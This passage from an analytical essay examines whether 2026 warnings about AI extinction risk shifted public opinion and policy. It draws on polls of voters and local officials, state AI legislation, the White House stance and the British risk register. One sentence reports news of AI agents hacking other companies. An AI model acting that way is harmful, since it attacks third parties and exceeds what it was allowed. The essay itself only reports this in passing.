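However, the question is a poor test of warnings about extinction because it is about daily life. Someone could come to believe that AI might kill everyone in 2035 and still expect it to be useful next week. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also found that the share of respondents who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, but both surveys came before the warnings.

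YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as a series of warnings. Worry had been growing in America since at least 2025, so it might also have started rising in Britain before September.

Even a sudden jump would not have shown which statement of the risk caused it. Within a few days Americans heard Hubinger's percentage, Coxon's warning and Dario Amodei's call to slow development, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed. They also read about AI agents hacking other companies. Nobody randomly assigned people to hear only one of these.

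### Worried, but about other things first

Politicians respond to what voters care about most, and before September 2026 AI was low on the list. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

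About 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and about 25% of all voters thought so but did not make AI a top issue. That leaves about 2% of voters who did both, or about 7% of those who expected extinction. Another 4% or so of voters made AI a top issue without thinking extinction likely, which is about 5% of everyone else. Rounding could account for the difference, so expecting extinction seems to have made people barely more likely to treat AI as a political priority.

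People who said extinction was likely may not have meant it seriously. Similarly, the college graduates who gave 2% and then 1 in 30 million may have had no settled number in mind. Or people may have believed extinction was likely but thought that voting would not help. Either way, a framing that persuaded more people that extinction was likely might have had almost no effect on what they asked of their representatives.

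Open questions produce similar results. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked people in mid-June to name the most important political issue in their own words. The economy led with 34%. Climate made the list with 1%, but AI did not appear as a category. Some people who said "economy" may have been thinking about jobs lost to AI without saying so.

Napolitan asks this question nearly every week, so its later results would test the September warnings better than most of the new polls. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten want the government to keep AI under human control, but this doesn't show how they rank that goal against issues like inflation or immigration, because respondents compared it with other aims for AI policy, such as protecting workers.

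Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public gives an issue low priority, lobbyists and institutions mostly decide the outcome. Their June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries found that people gave AI low priority. The journalists who discussed The Argument's poll expected opinion to harden once people felt the effects themselves, and one worried that this would take a crisis. It may already be happening with data centres, which voters can see being built nearby. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections.

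### How officials respond

The clearest evidence on officials comes from two surveys of people elected to American county, city and township governments. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 of them in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties. The share expecting AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

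Concern and support for rules therefore rose together among officials, but Hatz and colleagues did not test what caused the change. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the second ran in the weeks around the publication of the CAIS statement on extinction. Officials may have responded to ChatGPT, to the warnings or to their constituents. Hatz and colleagues also found that party shaped officials' policy preferences more than their expectations of AI, much as it did with voters in 2026. Among the officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% did not expect to have to make any in the next few years.

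The laws that followed dealt mainly with specific uses of AI. State legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and passed 14. Hatz and colleagues mention laws about AI in policing, automated profiling and faked videos in political advertisements. These are the kinds of present harm that caused the most concern in the Zurich experiments. Trippenbach and colleagues would also predict this focus, although legislators may simply find it easier to write laws about things that already exist.

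Polls have not changed the White House's position. Trump rejected calls to slow AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage, and he dismissed warnings about extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought competing with China was highly important, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But few thought that either party would handle the issue better, so neither has an obvious incentive to act. Lundgren and Tallberg describe American policy as less consistent with public preferences than the European Union's or China's. They also found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did, and most legislators come from that group.

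In November 2026, after Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings, the British government called for humans to keep control of AI. The order of events can't establish that the warnings prompted the call, let alone that ministers would have acted differently if Hubinger had written "1% a year".

Evidence from outside AI shows more clearly that the wording of a probability can change what professionals do. Twice as many clinicians refused to discharge a patient when they read "20 out of every 100" instead of "20%". But those clinicians had a patient's file and a decision to make that day, while a legislator who hears a p(doom) usually has no bill to vote on and no limit to compare it with. Lina Khan, who ran a regulator, described a 15% chance of doom as optimism, while Hubinger gave a slightly lower minimum estimate as a warning.

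The British risk register switched to a five-year period for accidents after the House of Lords committee objected. This is the nearest thing to a documented case of a government changing how it states a risk. An accident that moves up a band as a result may attract more planning, but the register itself does not commit a department to spend money or pass a law.
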